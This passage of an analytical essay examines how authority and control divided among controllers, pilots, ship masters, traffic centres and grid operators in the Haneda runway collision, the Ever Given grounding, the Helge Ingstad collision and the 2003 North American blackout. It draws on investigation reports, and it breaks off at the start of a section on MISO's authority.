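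The captain told investigators that he remembered the controller saying "line up and wait", the standard permission to enter a runway and stop there. He also remembered a later takeoff clearance, but neither is on the recordings. The controller and the crew did not speak to each other again after the first officer's correct reply.

The captain and the controller both understood that the captain's plane was first to take off, but the captain wrongly thought the controller had put it ahead of the others because it was carrying earthquake supplies. The controller had checked the flight plan and decided that the flight did not qualify for priority. The captain's mistake could have made entering the runway immediately seem more natural, since a crew that believes it has priority may expect the runway to be free.

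The crew also did not know about Flight 516. The controller had cleared it to land 14 seconds before the crew first called on the tower frequency, and did not mention it in the message to them.

A few minutes earlier, another controller had told the same crew to "hold short" of a different runway. The crew repeated the instruction, and the two pilots agreed they would stop. At C5, the controller used "taxi to holding point", the manual's wording for an aircraft that would take off from an intersection but could not yet enter the runway. The instruction was correct, but the controller did not explicitly tell the crew to stay off the runway.

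The Japan Transport Safety Board lists "Number one" among nine factors that probably led the crew to take the instruction as permission, and has not yet established how much each contributed. The phrase plausibly influenced the captain, who repeated the number just before calling for the checklist. But he also remembered two clearances that nobody gave. He was in a hurry and believed he had priority, which could have led him to expect those clearances even if he had never heard the number.

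Some other factors probably mattered less. Red stop lights at the runway entrances were out of service, but controllers normally used them only when visibility was down to 600 metres or likely to fall. Visibility that evening was at least 10 kilometres, so the lights would probably have been off anyway. The coast guard's base also radioed the crew about borrowing a power supply vehicle, but its detailed question came 13 seconds after they had crossed the line. An earlier call came while they were running the checklist and might have distracted them.

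The Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report (2025) added the captain's fatigue to the matters under analysis, along with the fact that he had not flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days. The coast guard's Haneda base also had no sterile cockpit rule, which bars unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. The pilots may not have confirmed with each other that no aircraft was approaching to land, although the captain said they had looked left and right.

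The controller had formal authority over the runway but had not cleared the plane to enter it. The words "number one" may have influenced the crew, but they did not give the controller control in the engineers' sense, which requires events to develop as the controlling party wants. For 74 seconds, the controller believed the plane was waiting at C5, while its crew believed the controller had sent them onto the runway.

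### A request to tighten the arrival queue

Two seconds before the coast guard plane crossed the holding line, the radar unit that guides aircraft towards Haneda asked the tower controller for an exception to its spacing rule for arrivals. The unit normally handed over arrivals for runway 34R seven or twelve nautical miles apart, but it was not supposed to use the shorter gap three times in a row, because the tower needed room for take-offs. Arrivals from the north were bunching up, and the unit wanted to use three shorter gaps in a row for aircraft due to land about 15 minutes later.

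The tower controller looked away from the window to check a display of aircraft on the ground, saw that many departures were due then, and refused the request. As with a request between countries, the tower was free to refuse and could do so quickly. But the controller took their attention off the runway to consider the request, and the coast guard plane entered the runway during that time.

A tower coordinator standing behind the controller was normally responsible for agreeing landing gaps. Another member of the radar unit made the same request to the coordinator at almost the same time, and the coordinator also refused. The controller therefore did not need to handle the request.

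### The alert nobody used

At 17:46:20, seven seconds after the plane crossed the line, a warning appeared on the tower's ground displays. It came from the runway occupancy monitoring support system, which compares the positions of aircraft on the ground and in the air. At Haneda, it was designed to warn controllers when an arriving aircraft was within about 48 seconds of the runway and another aircraft was beyond the holding line. The runway turned yellow on the display and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour, but the system made no sound.

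The warning began 67 seconds before the collision. Flight 516 was still more than 500 feet above the ground, so the controller had time to tell its crew to abandon the landing. But the controller, the tower coordinator and the controller in charge of the nearby taxiways all had no memory of seeing the warning.

All three distrusted the system. It sometimes issued warnings when no two aircraft were using the same runway, because its designers had allowed a margin for errors in measuring position. It could also issue them during normal, safe operations. All three had learned to disregard the system, which is the opposite of automation bias. Whether this was reasonable depends partly on how many of the warnings were false, and the Japan Transport Safety Board gives no figure.

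Haneda's tower had used the system since the 2010 financial year but had no rules for responding to a warning, no formal training and no material explaining how the system worked. The defence ministry's tower at New Chitose, where Flight 516 had taken off that afternoon, had used a similar system with three levels of audible alarm since 2013. Haneda could therefore have had an audible alarm years before the accident.

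### A question about the wrong aircraft

A departure coordinator in the radar unit, looking at another display, noticed that the coast guard plane appeared to be on the runway. The coordinator assumed that Flight 516 would have to abandon its landing, but the tower had not reported that it was doing so. At 17:47:12, about 15 seconds before the collision, the coordinator asked the tower what was happening with Flight 516.

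The tower controller looked at the airliner, saw a normal approach and did not understand the question. Flight 516 was then about 100 feet above the ground. If the coordinator had said that the coast guard plane was on the runway, the controller might still have been able to order the airliner to climb away. Like the Karlsruhe controllers before the Überlingen collision, the coordinator had the crucial information but no direct responsibility for either aircraft. Unlike them, the coordinator reached the responsible controller, but the question did not mention the coast guard plane.

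The tower controller was also watching Flight 516 to time the coast guard plane's entry onto the runway. The plane had to enter as soon as the airliner passed C5 if it was to take off before the next landing. The controller was waiting to give the permission that the coast guard crew thought they already had.

Flight 516 touched down at about 17:47:26 and hit the coast guard plane almost immediately. Five of the six people on the smaller plane died, and the captain survived with serious injuries. Everyone on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it, though one person was seriously injured.

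None of the three pilots in the airliner's cockpit saw the coast guard plane until just before the impact. The night was moonless, and the plane's lights visible from behind were white, like the runway lights around it. In March 2025, investigators put a plane of the same type on a runway at Chubu airport at night and photographed it from approaching aircraft. They repeated the experiment with the plane's lights changed to red. They are still analysing the results, along with the possible effect of the head-up displays that two of Flight 516's pilots were using.

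### Why the warning had so little effect

The *Japan News* editorial *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026) blamed the tower controller for neglecting a duty to keep take-offs and landings safe. It also acknowledged that people will always make errors and that machines or colleagues must be able to compensate for them. The second point fits the evidence better. The controller missed the warning, but managers had installed the warning system without deciding what controllers should do when it went off.

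The Japan Transport Safety Board is examining a similarity between the Haneda collision and the 2001 near-collision of two Japan Airlines aircraft. In 2001, controllers had an alert that showed when aircraft were too close, but the investigation found that they had no rules for responding to it. They also had not learned that it might not work as designed. In 2024, Haneda's controllers had a different alert, again with no rules for its use. The investigators are asking whether the civil aviation authority had an effective way to evaluate new equipment and learn from the controllers who used it.

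Investigators are also looking at how the tower divided its work. It had a position for monitoring aircraft movements, but the person there normally watched runway 34L and was not responsible for 34R, where the collision happened. Another observer could have helped that evening only if their job included watching 34R.

### What changed in phraseology and alarms

Soon after the accident, Japan's transport ministry temporarily stopped controllers from telling departing crews their place in the take-off order. This removed a possible source of confusion but also gave pilots less information about when they would leave. Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026) describes longer-term measures. The authorities revised their handbook on communication between pilots and controllers in June 2025. They also produced guides for eight major airports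 explaining what controllers intend when they give pilots particular information. The captain at Haneda had heard the number correctly but misunderstood why the controller gave it, so such explanations address at least part of the problem.

Since December 2025, pilots who use airports in controlled airspace have also had to train in crew resource management, which teaches crews to communicate and check each other's decisions.

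The Japan News reports that the runway warning now has an audible alarm. A controller can hear it while looking out of the window or dealing with another request, but it could become a distraction if false warnings remain common. Controllers still need a clear rule for responding to it.

Japan also plans to install more runway status lights at the eight airports. These red lights in the pavement come on automatically when a runway is unsafe to enter or use for take-off. A crew that wrongly believed it had permission would see the warning even if no controller had noticed the mistake.

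In April 2025, the authorities created a new post to coordinate departures and arrivals and assigned 56 controllers to it at seven airports. This could protect the runway controller from interruptions. But Haneda's tower already had a coordinator for landing gaps on the evening of the collision, and the radar unit still called the runway controller. The new post will help only if other units direct their requests to it.

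### An unfinished investigation

The Japan Transport Safety Board had not published its final report by September 2026, when Japan told a regional aviation conference that the investigation was still under way. The Board still had to hold a hearing and seek comments from the people and organisations involved and from the other countries taking part, so its account of why the crew entered the runway could change.

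Police opened a separate inquiry in the week of the collision. According to TRT World's *Japanese police investigate possible negligence in Tokyo runway crash*, Japanese media reported that officers were investigating possible professional negligence, the offence for which courts convicted two controllers after the 2001 near-collision. The safety investigators' findings about the missing rules and training will not determine whether anyone at Haneda committed a crime.

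## Ever Given 2021 and Helge Ingstad 2018: ship pilots and traffic centres

A ship's captain, whom maritime law calls the master, remains in command even when a pilot or a traffic centre is involved. In narrow or busy water, the master often has to take on a pilot, a specialist who knows the channel, and may also receive radio messages from a traffic centre on shore. Yet when the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, two pilots had been giving its steering and engine orders. When the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in November 2018, a traffic centre had the power to direct both ships but barely used it.

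### Masters, pilots and traffic centres

Under international watchkeeping standards, the master still has a duty to keep the ship safe when a pilot is aboard. The pilot's guidance is therefore advisory, even where the law requires the ship to carry a pilot. In practice the pilot usually has the "con", which means giving rudder and engine orders directly to the crew. In a narrow channel the pilot seldom has time to propose each manoeuvre to the master and wait for the order. The master watches, and can countermand an order or take back the con.

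English law once excused a shipowner if the fault lay with a pilot the ship was required to take. Parliament abolished that defence in the Pilotage Act 1913. Under the current Act, from 1987, compulsory pilotage does not affect the liability of the owner or master, while a pilot's own liability for negligence is limited to £1,000 plus the pilotage fee. These rules give people harmed by a ship a party worth suing, but the owner's liability under them is not evidence of who was steering.

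The Panama Canal is the best-known exception. Its regulations give the pilot control of the ship's navigation and movement, and the canal authority can be liable for damage its pilots cause.

A traffic centre, or vessel traffic service, follows ships by radar and radio. The *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (1997) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, applied at the time of both accidents. They describe three services. An information service gives ships essential facts in time to make their own decisions, a navigational assistance service helps a particular ship, and a traffic organisation service plans movements to prevent dangerous situations.

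A centre's message can contain information, advice, a warning or an instruction, and IMO's standard phrases require the operator to make clear which it is. The difference matters because an instruction places a legal obligation on the ship, as IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, points out in its draft *Revision of Guideline 1089* (2020). Even an instruction should state only the result the centre wants. The master or pilot chooses the course and engine settings, whereas an air traffic controller can tell a crew which heading and altitude to fly.

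### Held in the queue at Suez

The Ever Given was 400 metres long and carrying containers from Malaysia to Rotterdam. It flew Panama's flag, so Panama investigated the grounding. The Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report Grounding of MV Ever Given at Suez Canal* draws on the ship's voyage data recorder and statements from the crew. The Suez Canal Authority, which runs the canal and employs the pilots, gave the investigators very little information, so the report describes the pilots' actions without their own explanations.

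The ship anchored south of the canal at 00:24 on 23 March. By about 02:30 the wind was gusting to 35 knots, and the anchor began to drag. A nearby ship of similar size was also dragging its anchor. The master raised the anchor and told port control that he intended to move to a safer anchorage outside the waiting area. Port control instructed him to hold position, because the convoy was about to start and a pilot was on the way. The pilot boarded at 05:48, almost two hours after the anchor had come up.

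Ships pass through the canal in convoys, with one northbound convoy a day. Port control had told the master to follow another container ship, the Cosco Galaxy. The pilot said the order had changed and the Ever Given would go third, ahead of all the other container ships. As they approached the channel, port control spoke to the pilot in Arabic, and he broke off the approach and turned away. When the master asked why, the pilot told him the order had changed back. The Ever Given entered fifth, behind the Cosco Galaxy.

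Panama's investigators concluded that the pilot did not have up-to-date information about the convoy. They did not list the changes of order among the causes of the grounding, and the recorder data contain no evidence that third place would have been safer. But the changes show how little say the master had. Port control decided when his ship would leave and which ship it would follow, and he learned of these decisions from a pilot who had been misinformed.

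The instruction to hold position probably mattered more. It kept the ship in the convoy when the master had wanted to take it elsewhere because of the wind, though it did not force him to enter the canal.

### Speed, banks and rudder orders

Two new pilots boarded at 07:16, and the first pilot left a few minutes later. One of the two took the con while the other monitored. About then, the wind strengthened, and blowing sand reduced visibility for a couple of minutes. The pilots and the master struggled to keep the ship in the middle of the channel, so the conning pilot ordered more speed to help with steering.

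A rudder works better when water flows past it faster, but in a shallow, narrow channel, extra speed also makes a ship harder to handle. Water speeds up as it squeezes beneath and beside the hull, and its pressure falls. The ship sinks lower, an effect called squat, and responds less well to the rudder. If the ship is close to one bank, the low pressure pulls the stern towards that bank, while water building up ahead pushes the bow away. The ship can then swing violently towards the opposite side.

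These forces grow roughly with the square of the ship's speed through the water. The canal's speed limit was 8.64 knots, and the recorder showed 10.6 knots through the water a minute before the grounding. The ratio of the forces at those two speeds is:

(10.6 / 8.64)² ≈ 1.5

They were therefore about 50% stronger than they would have been at 8.64 knots. The ship's speed over the ground, which includes the effect of any current, was 12 to 13 knots. Panama's investigators called this speed hazardous but noted that ships often exceed the limit in the canal.

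The pilot who had left earlier had told the helmsman which course to steer. A helmsman given a course chooses the rudder angles and makes small corrections himself. The new pilot instead gave rudder orders, mostly "hard to port" or "hard to starboard". The helmsman held each angle until the next order, so the pilot decided nearly every movement of the rudder.

### The last eight minutes

The pilots spoke to the helmsman in English but to each other in Arabic, which the ship's Indian crew did not understand. Panama's investigators had the recording translated. The table below shows their extracts alongside the recorder's data and the crew's account. All times are local.

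| Time | Orders and conversation | Movement of the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 07:33 | The monitoring pilot tells the conning pilot that the ship is "not going right". | |
| 07:35 | A pilot wants to slow down because the gap to the ship ahead is shrinking. | |
| 07:36 | The monitoring pilot urges his colleague to give the helmsman a course and reduce speed. | The ship is on the starboard side of the canal. |
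| 07:37 | The conning pilot reduces engine speed and orders a turn to port, then hard to starboard to stop the turn. The monitoring pilot calls for more speed, and the conning pilot orders it. | The rudder is 35 degrees to starboard, but the ship keeps turning to port. |
| 07:38 | The helmsman reports that the ship is starting to turn to starboard. The conning pilot orders 20 degrees to port, then hard to port. | Close to the port bank, the ship swings quickly away from it. |
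| 07:39 | The monitoring pilot shouts at his colleague to give the helmsman a course. The conning pilot cuts the engine to half ahead. | The swing to starboard continues. |
| 07:40 | The monitoring pilot asks again for a course. A pilot calls a tug for help. The conning pilot increases engine speed again. | The rudder is 35 degrees to port, but the ship is still turning to starboard. |
| 07:41 | | The ship hits the eastern bank at about 12 knots over the ground. |

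The rudder moved as the conning pilot ordered, hard to starboard and then, after he reversed the order, hard to port. The other pilot repeatedly asked for a course, but his requests did not affect the rudder. His call for more speed took effect once the conning pilot repeated it to the crew.

The master told investigators that he ordered the rudder to midships at least twice, when the ship was turning very fast towards a bank. Panama's report accepts that he intervened but gives no times, so his orders cannot be matched to particular rudder movements.

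In the last three minutes nobody controlled where the ship went, although the conning pilot still decided the rudder's position. The pilot had the rudder hard to port, and the ship turned to starboard anyway. Panama's investigators thought that the loss of steering had probably begun at 07:17, when wind from the south was pushing the ship towards the port bank. By 07:25 the ship was swinging from side to side.

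### Could the master have refused?

Panama's report on the Ever Given concludes that under the canal's rules the captain is always in command and the pilots only advise. It adds that he should have taken command when the navigation got out of hand, but that "the control of the orders was always in charge of the pilots". These findings can both be true, because the captain's formal authority under the rules is a separate matter from who controlled the orders on the bridge.

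The master's best opportunity to refuse came before the ship entered the canal. The canal's rules required two escort tugs for container ships of 170,000 tons or more on the Suez scale of net tonnage. The Ever Given measured 208,995 tons and had no escort tugs, so the master could have cited the rules if he had declined to enter without them in a strong wind. The ship was carrying the 2015 edition of the rules, although a 2020 edition was in force. The pilots' job included seeing that ships followed the rules, but they did not object to the old edition or ask for tugs.

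If the master had refused, the ship would probably have lost its place in that day's convoy. A long delay is expensive for a container ship, and port control had already turned down his attempt to leave the anchorage. Still, he had several hours in which he could have refused without endangering anyone.

Inside the canal the master's position was much worse. He could not turn round, because the ship was longer than the canal's width, which was about 313 metres at the surface and 121 at the bottom. Slowing down would have weakened the bank forces but also made the rudder less effective in a crosswind. He could have taken the con, and the helmsman would presumably have obeyed him, as he had obeyed the pilots. But the master would then have been overruling two local pilots who knew the canal better than he did. Panama's investigators suggest that the presence of two pilots may have reassured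 him.

The master also lacked the most useful information on the bridge, which was that at 07:36 one of the pilots thought the ship should slow down and steer a steady course. Had the pilots argued in English, he could have sided with one against the other, which is easier than contradicting both, and he would have had about five minutes to act. That might not have been enough, since the ship had been swinging for more than ten minutes. It is hard to identify any order after 07:38 that would clearly have saved it.

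The criticism of the master is therefore fairest for the period before he entered the canal. Panama's investigators recommended that Suez pilots discuss navigation in English and that the master and pilots agree beforehand who will give orders to the helmsman. Both measures would make it easier for a master to use his right to intervene.

### The Suez Canal Authority's position

The Suez Canal Authority held the Ever Given's master responsible. Its rules make pilotage compulsory but leave responsibility with the master, even when he lets a pilot give orders directly. In May 2021 its investigators blamed the ship's speed and handling and denied that the Authority had made any mistake. Lawyers for the ship's owner argued in an Egyptian court that the Authority should not have let the ship enter in such weather and should have provided suitable tugs.

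The grounding closed the canal for six days, and 429 ships were waiting by 29 March. The Authority claimed $916 million in compensation, later reduced the claim to $550 million, and kept the ship in the Great Bitter Lake until the two sides reached a confidential settlement in July. No court decided whether the master, the pilots or the Authority was at fault.

The Authority's position was a sound reading of its own rules but a much weaker account of who determined what the ship did. The Authority wrote the rules, which left the ship liable, and it also supplied the pilots and allowed the ship to enter without tugs. Panama's investigators found that the Suez Canal's traffic managers, the pilots and the master had all failed to assess the weather properly. In the Panama Canal, where the pilot has formal control, the authority that trains and assigns pilots also bears more of the cost of their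 mistakes.

### A frigate that the traffic centre forgot

Almost the opposite happened in Norway, where the Fedje traffic centre had formal power over ships in the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen. Vessels of 24 metres or more needed its permission to enter the area, and it was supposed to monitor them, inform them about other traffic, organise their movements and issue orders if necessary. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) shows that the centre did little of this on the night of the collision.

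The frigate Helge Ingstad was sailing south with 137 people on board. At 02:38 its officer of the watch, who was in charge of navigation, telephoned the traffic centre and described the planned route. The operator for the northern area logged the call and saw an echo on an overview screen that he took to be the frigate. Operators normally plotted each ship on the radar as it entered the area so that the system would display its course and speed, but he did not plot the frigate.

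Most other ships would have appeared on his screen anyway, because they broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). The frigate's crew had set its AIS to receive only. Norwegian naval ships had generally sailed this way since 2014, although the navy's rules described it as an exception that required extra vigilance.

The centre had been able to receive an encrypted military version of AIS since 2015. The navy and the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which ran the centre, had discussed using it, but the talks petered out, apparently partly because people wrongly believed the centre lacked the right encryption key.

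Meanwhile the tanker Sola TS was preparing to leave the Sture oil terminal with a cargo of crude oil and a pilot on board. At 03:45 the pilot told the centre by radio that the tanker was leaving. The operator zoomed in on the terminal, and his screen showed more of the water to the south than to the north. He saw three ships coming from the south and judged that the tanker had time to turn. The frigate was 5.65 nautical miles to the north, outside the area shown on his main screen.

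The centre was not unusually busy, exchanging 11 calls with nine vessels in the hour after the frigate entered. But its operators regarded a tanker's departure as the pilot's business and did not think it natural to oversee it. When the pilot needed to know which ship was approaching, he asked the centre.

### Three minutes of warnings

The tanker's pilot noticed a southbound ship that would cross his path and asked the master for its AIS data. There was none, so he called the traffic centre.

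| Time | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:58:03 | 192 | The pilot asks the centre which ship is approaching. |
| 03:58:30 | 165 | The operator replies that he has no information about it. |
| 03:58:54 | 141 | The operator plots the echo and sees that the ships are on course to collide. |
| 03:59:30 | 105 | The frigate begins a slight turn to port. |
| 03:59:47 | 88 | The operator remembers the frigate's call and tells the pilot that the ship may be the Helge Ingstad. |
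| 04:00:08 | 67 | The pilot tells the frigate's watch officer to turn to starboard immediately. |
| 04:00:11 | 64 | The officer refuses, saying that this would take the frigate too close to something on that side. |
| 04:00:44 | 31 | The operator calls the frigate and says, "you must do something". |
| 04:00:50 | 25 | The pilot orders the tanker's engines full astern. |
| 04:01:03 | 12 | The operator tells the frigate that there will be a collision. |
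| 04:01:15 | 0 | The ships collide. |

The officer believed the tanker was a stationary object near the terminal, and he was refusing to turn towards it. He thought the radio call came from one of the three northbound ships on his other side, asking for more room. The pilot gave the tanker's name and told him which way to turn, but did not explain that the brightly lit object ahead was the tanker. The question from the radar unit at Haneda had failed for a similar reason, because the unit did not mention the plane on the runway.

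The operator waited 110 seconds between plotting the collision course and calling the frigate. The ships had briefly appeared likely to pass clear of each other, and later he did not want to interrupt the pilot's conversation with the frigate. When he did call, he did not tell the officer what the danger was or what result the centre wanted. Five months earlier, an internal review at Fedje had noted that operators rarely used the words that mark a message as information, advice, a warning or an instruction.

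An earlier message would have had a much better chance. At 03:45, the pilot announced the tanker's departure in Norwegian on the centre's channel. The frigate's crew was monitoring that channel, but the two watch officers were just starting their handover and apparently missed the announcement. They might also have missed a general announcement from the centre. A call to the frigate by name would have been harder to miss, and at 03:45 it would have left the crew 16 minutes to find the tanker.

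### What the investigators found

The Accident Investigation Board Norway traced the centre's failure to the Coastal Administration, which had not put in place the staffing, technology or working methods needed to monitor traffic properly. The system's automatic plotting and alarms also did not suit the operators' work. As a result, the operator had a poor overview, gave neither ship adequate information in time, and did not organise the traffic so that the tanker could leave safely. The Board recommended that the Administration review its staffing, tasks and equipment and improve how its centres inform ships about other traffic.

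The frigate's crew had better ways to discover the tanker than the centre's late warnings. Seven people were on the bridge watch, but two were trainees, and one lookout had gone to eat while the officers changed over. The officers had talked about the lit object. One later said he had selected its AIS symbol and read the name "Sola TS", but his replacement took the symbol for a fixed installation. The helmsman realised the object was a ship but assumed the officers knew.

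The frigate's radar gave collision alarms only for ships the crew had chosen to track. They were not tracking the tanker because they thought it was stationary. The four ships they were tracking set off 12 alarms in the last 15 minutes, which probably drew the officer's attention towards traffic he already had under control. When the pilot called, the officer had to walk about 1.5 metres from his radar display to reach the radio handset, so he could not easily check the display as he answered.

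The investigators also looked at how such an inexperienced officer came to be in charge. The navy was short of navigators and was clearing officers for watch duty sooner than before, then making some of them responsible for training others.

The tanker's master had left forward-facing deck lights on so that the crew could secure equipment before reaching the open sea. The lights made it hard for the frigate's crew to see the tanker's navigation lights and the signal lamp that the tanker's master flashed at them. The tanker's crew and pilot had seen the frigate and tried to prevent the collision, but they had not plotted the frigate on radar and had talked little about the traffic. The investigators thought that better teamwork could have given them more time to identify and warn the frigate.

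The tanker's pilot, like the second pair of pilots at Suez, had the con and used a language the crew did not share. He and the master had agreed that he would talk to the tugs and the centre in Norwegian and pass on anything important in English. They worked together in the final minutes. The master operated the signal lamp at the pilot's request and called for the engines to stop, and the pilot then ordered full astern. The division between master and pilot explains much less of this accident than of the Ever Given's grounding.

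### The case against the watch officer

The frigate sank after the collision, and the navy later scrapped it. All 137 people on board survived. Prosecutors charged one person, the officer of the watch, who had been on duty for eight minutes, according to LBC's *Norwegian navy commander found guilty of negligence over frigate sinking*.

In May 2023 the Hordaland District Court convicted the Helge Ingstad's duty officer of negligence and gave him a suspended 60-day sentence, half of what prosecutors had sought. NewsinEnglish.no's *Doomed frigate's duty officer convicted* (2023) reports that the court found he had paid too little attention to his radar, had not responded properly to the radio warnings and had changed course without being sure what he was avoiding. The court held that nothing the tanker's crew, its pilot or others had done was extraordinary enough to excuse him. One lay judge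 dissented, blaming the navy for putting such an inexperienced officer in charge.

The officer appealed, arguing that he was new to the job and that other people had been on the bridge. The appeal court unanimously upheld the conviction and sentence in December 2023. According to The Maritime Executive's *Appeals Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Lost Frigate's Conning Officer* (2023), the court counted the others' presence against him, because he knew what they could do and was responsible for using them, but never told them he was unsure about the object or asked anyone to check it.

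That reasoning is persuasive but incomplete. The officer had the authority to turn the frigate, a radar in front of him and a crew to help. He had much more freedom to act than the Ever Given's master had in the canal. The dissenting judge's objection concerns the officer's ability, which in the engineers' ordering should at least match his authority. The navy had given him authority over a warship and two trainees before he had the experience to use it well. This supports holding the navy responsible too, but he still had a duty to check an object he was unsure about.

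The officer decided not to take the case to Norway's Supreme Court, as NewsinEnglish.no's *Doomed frigate's duty chief drops appeal* reports, and stayed in the navy. The Maritime Executive adds that the tanker's owner paid $27 million in 2022 to settle a claim over the loss of the frigate. Prosecutors also obtained a penalty of about $1 million against the Norwegian state for the navy's negligence.

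## The 2003 North American blackout: a grid coordinator and the companies it advised

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. It was doubtful whether the coordinating centre in Ohio could give the local electricity company orders, whereas the traffic centre in Norway had clear power over the two ships but barely used it. Neither the coordinating centre nor the company had an accurate picture of the company's lines.

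The US and Canadian governments set up a joint inquiry the day after the blackout. Most of what follows comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

### Who ran the grid

Many companies operate parts of a grid, but electrically it is a single machine. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and power divides among all the available lines. When one line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to the others, including those owned by neighbouring companies.

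In 2003 North America had about 140 control areas, each with one operator that balanced generation and demand. FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the one to its south. Reliability coordinators above them monitored wider regions and coordinated the response to emergencies. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 control areas, and AEP's was PJM Interconnection.

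The industry's rules came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary body founded after a large blackout in 1965. The rules gave control area operators the main responsibility for reliability. Under the "N-1" rule, an operator had to run its system so that losing any one line or generator would not start a chain of failures. After such a loss, the operator had 30 minutes to make the system safe against the next loss.

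### How operators see the grid

Equipment at power plants and substations sends readings to the control rooms. No one can watch them all, so alarm software alerts the operators when a line disconnects or a reading passes a limit.

Some readings are missing or wrong. A state estimator is a program that combines the readings with a mathematical model of the grid to work out the voltages and power flows everywhere. The usual method looks for the set of voltages, x, that gives the smallest value of:

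Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading the model predicts for that meter, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error, so accurate meters count for more. If even the smallest value is large, either some readings are wrong or the model does not match the real grid.

Suppose two identical lines between the same two substations carry 600 megawatts (MW) in total, and one of them disconnects. The meters now read 600 and 0. A model that still has both lines in service must give them equal flows, so its best fit is 300 MW on each line, which differs from each meter reading by 300 MW.

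Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's result and calculates what the next failure would do. In its simplest form, the calculation for losing line B is:

new flow on line A = present flow on A + (share of B's flow that moves to A × present flow on B)

Suppose line A carries 700 MW and line B carries 800 MW, and half of B's flow would move to A if B failed. A would then have to carry 1,100 MW. If A's emergency limit is 1,000 MW, the operators have to act before B fails, even though neither line is overloaded yet. This calculation starts from an estimate of the current flows, so errors in that estimate carry into the result.

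### Two control rooms lose their tools

MISO's estimator stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 because its model did not include the loss of a line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again. A line in southern Ohio, in PJM's region, had disconnected at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was working, and they did not check with PJM until about 15:30. The line's loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system, but it helped leave MISO without a working contingency analysis until 15:41.

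FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, apparently because it had stalled while processing an alarm. The system was not set up to warn operators that the alarms had failed. The main server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the software, which was still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later.

Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They had not told the control room about the failures, and they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The company's computers were still collecting accurate readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have searched for changes screen by screen, but they did not know they needed to.

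### Lines, trees and telephone calls

Until 15:05 FirstEnergy's system met the N-1 rule. The Task Force calculated that the system could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then three major lines disconnected in 36 minutes, each after touching a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was above its emergency limit, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load.

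| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects. | AEP, which owns the other end, calls FirstEnergy at 14:32. FirstEnergy has no record of it. |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects. | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices. |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again, after its own equipment has confirmed the 14:27 event. FirstEnergy's operator replies that he has had no alarms and sees no problem. |
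| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line disconnects. | |
| 15:35 | | AEP asks PJM to arrange a cut in power trades to relieve Star–South Canton. Neither knows that Hanna–Juniper is out. |
| 15:36 | | MISO warns FirstEnergy about an overload that would follow if Hanna–Juniper failed, not realising that it already has. |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects and stays out. | |
| 15:42 | | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
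| 15:46 | | The Perry nuclear plant calls FirstEnergy for the third time and warns that it may soon shut down. |
| 15:56 | | PJM tells FirstEnergy that the Sammis–Star line is above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy cannot confirm this. |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio. | |

### What the missing alarms did

An operator sees no alarms both when the alarm software has stopped and when it has nothing to report. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that their lines were working and used it to dismiss what callers told them. In the psychologists' terms, this was an error of omission. The controllers at Haneda, by contrast, ignored a warning that was working.

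The missing alarms also influenced AEP. A minute after FirstEnergy's second denial, AEP's staff decided to treat their own equipment's record of the event as a "fluke" and began looking for a fault in that equipment.

The operators' mistake is easier to understand because each caller knew only part of what was happening, and some of them were wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw the contact that disconnected Hanna–Juniper but reported a different line, and FirstEnergy's operator could see power flowing on the line they named. FirstEnergy's staff also rarely shared what callers had told them. As late as 15:56, one of them thought the trouble was in AEP's system.

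The dispute over Sammis–Star may also have come from differences in the limits used for the line. FirstEnergy's normal and emergency limits were both 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076. A load of 1,200 would therefore have exceeded PJM's emergency limit but stayed within FirstEnergy's normal limit. The Task Force could not establish when or why the limits began to differ.

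With working alarms, FirstEnergy would have known at 15:05 that it had lost a line. The next line might still have failed, because it went out 26 minutes later, within the 30 minutes the rules allowed for a response. But the operators would have had a reason to run a contingency analysis and start reducing the load. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting 1,000 MW of load by 15:41, about 15% of demand in the Cleveland and Akron area, would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

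Later the necessary cut rose to 1,500 MW, or about 22%. The Task Force is inconsistent about when a cut of that size would have come too late. It suggests in its summary that by 15:46 even that might not have worked, but concludes in its detailed analysis that making the cut at any time before Sammis–Star disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout.

### MISO's authority on paper and in practice

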